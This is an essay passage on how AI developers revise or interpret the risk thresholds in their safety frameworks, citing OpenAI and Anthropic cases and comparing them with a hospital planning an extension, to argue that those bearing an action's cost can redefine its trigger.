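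OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. An April 2025 revision let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the revision for quietly dropping OpenAI's commitment to test versions of its models that had received further training.

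The wording of a trigger can matter as much as its level, because two sides can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether its developer has to act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model with high hacking ability without all the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the disputed safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

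OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026 and interrupted valuable research on its most advanced models, so developers do sometimes accept real losses. But OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by stopping all frontier training while rivals continued.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has reached a threshold that calls for a response. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research requires a doubling, but METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from well below that to well above it, depending on the method, so the estimates did not establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by starting its response at a lower value, before the exact figure matters.

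These cases suggest that developers are more likely to keep a trigger when the action it requires would not put them far behind competitors. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, and their revisions were not necessarily mistakes, since an adaptive plan should change when planners learn something new. But if the people who would bear the burden of an action can also redefine its trigger, outsiders have little way to tell whether they changed it because they learned something or because the action was inconvenient.

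The hospital faces less competitive pressure, but it could make the same kind of change. It planned to start the extension if staff still spent more than ten minutes on each record at the end of year three. If money is short that year, its managers may decide that difficult records should not count. They could make this harder by defining now what counts as a record, having an auditor do the timing, and setting aside the extension's money before anyone knows the result.
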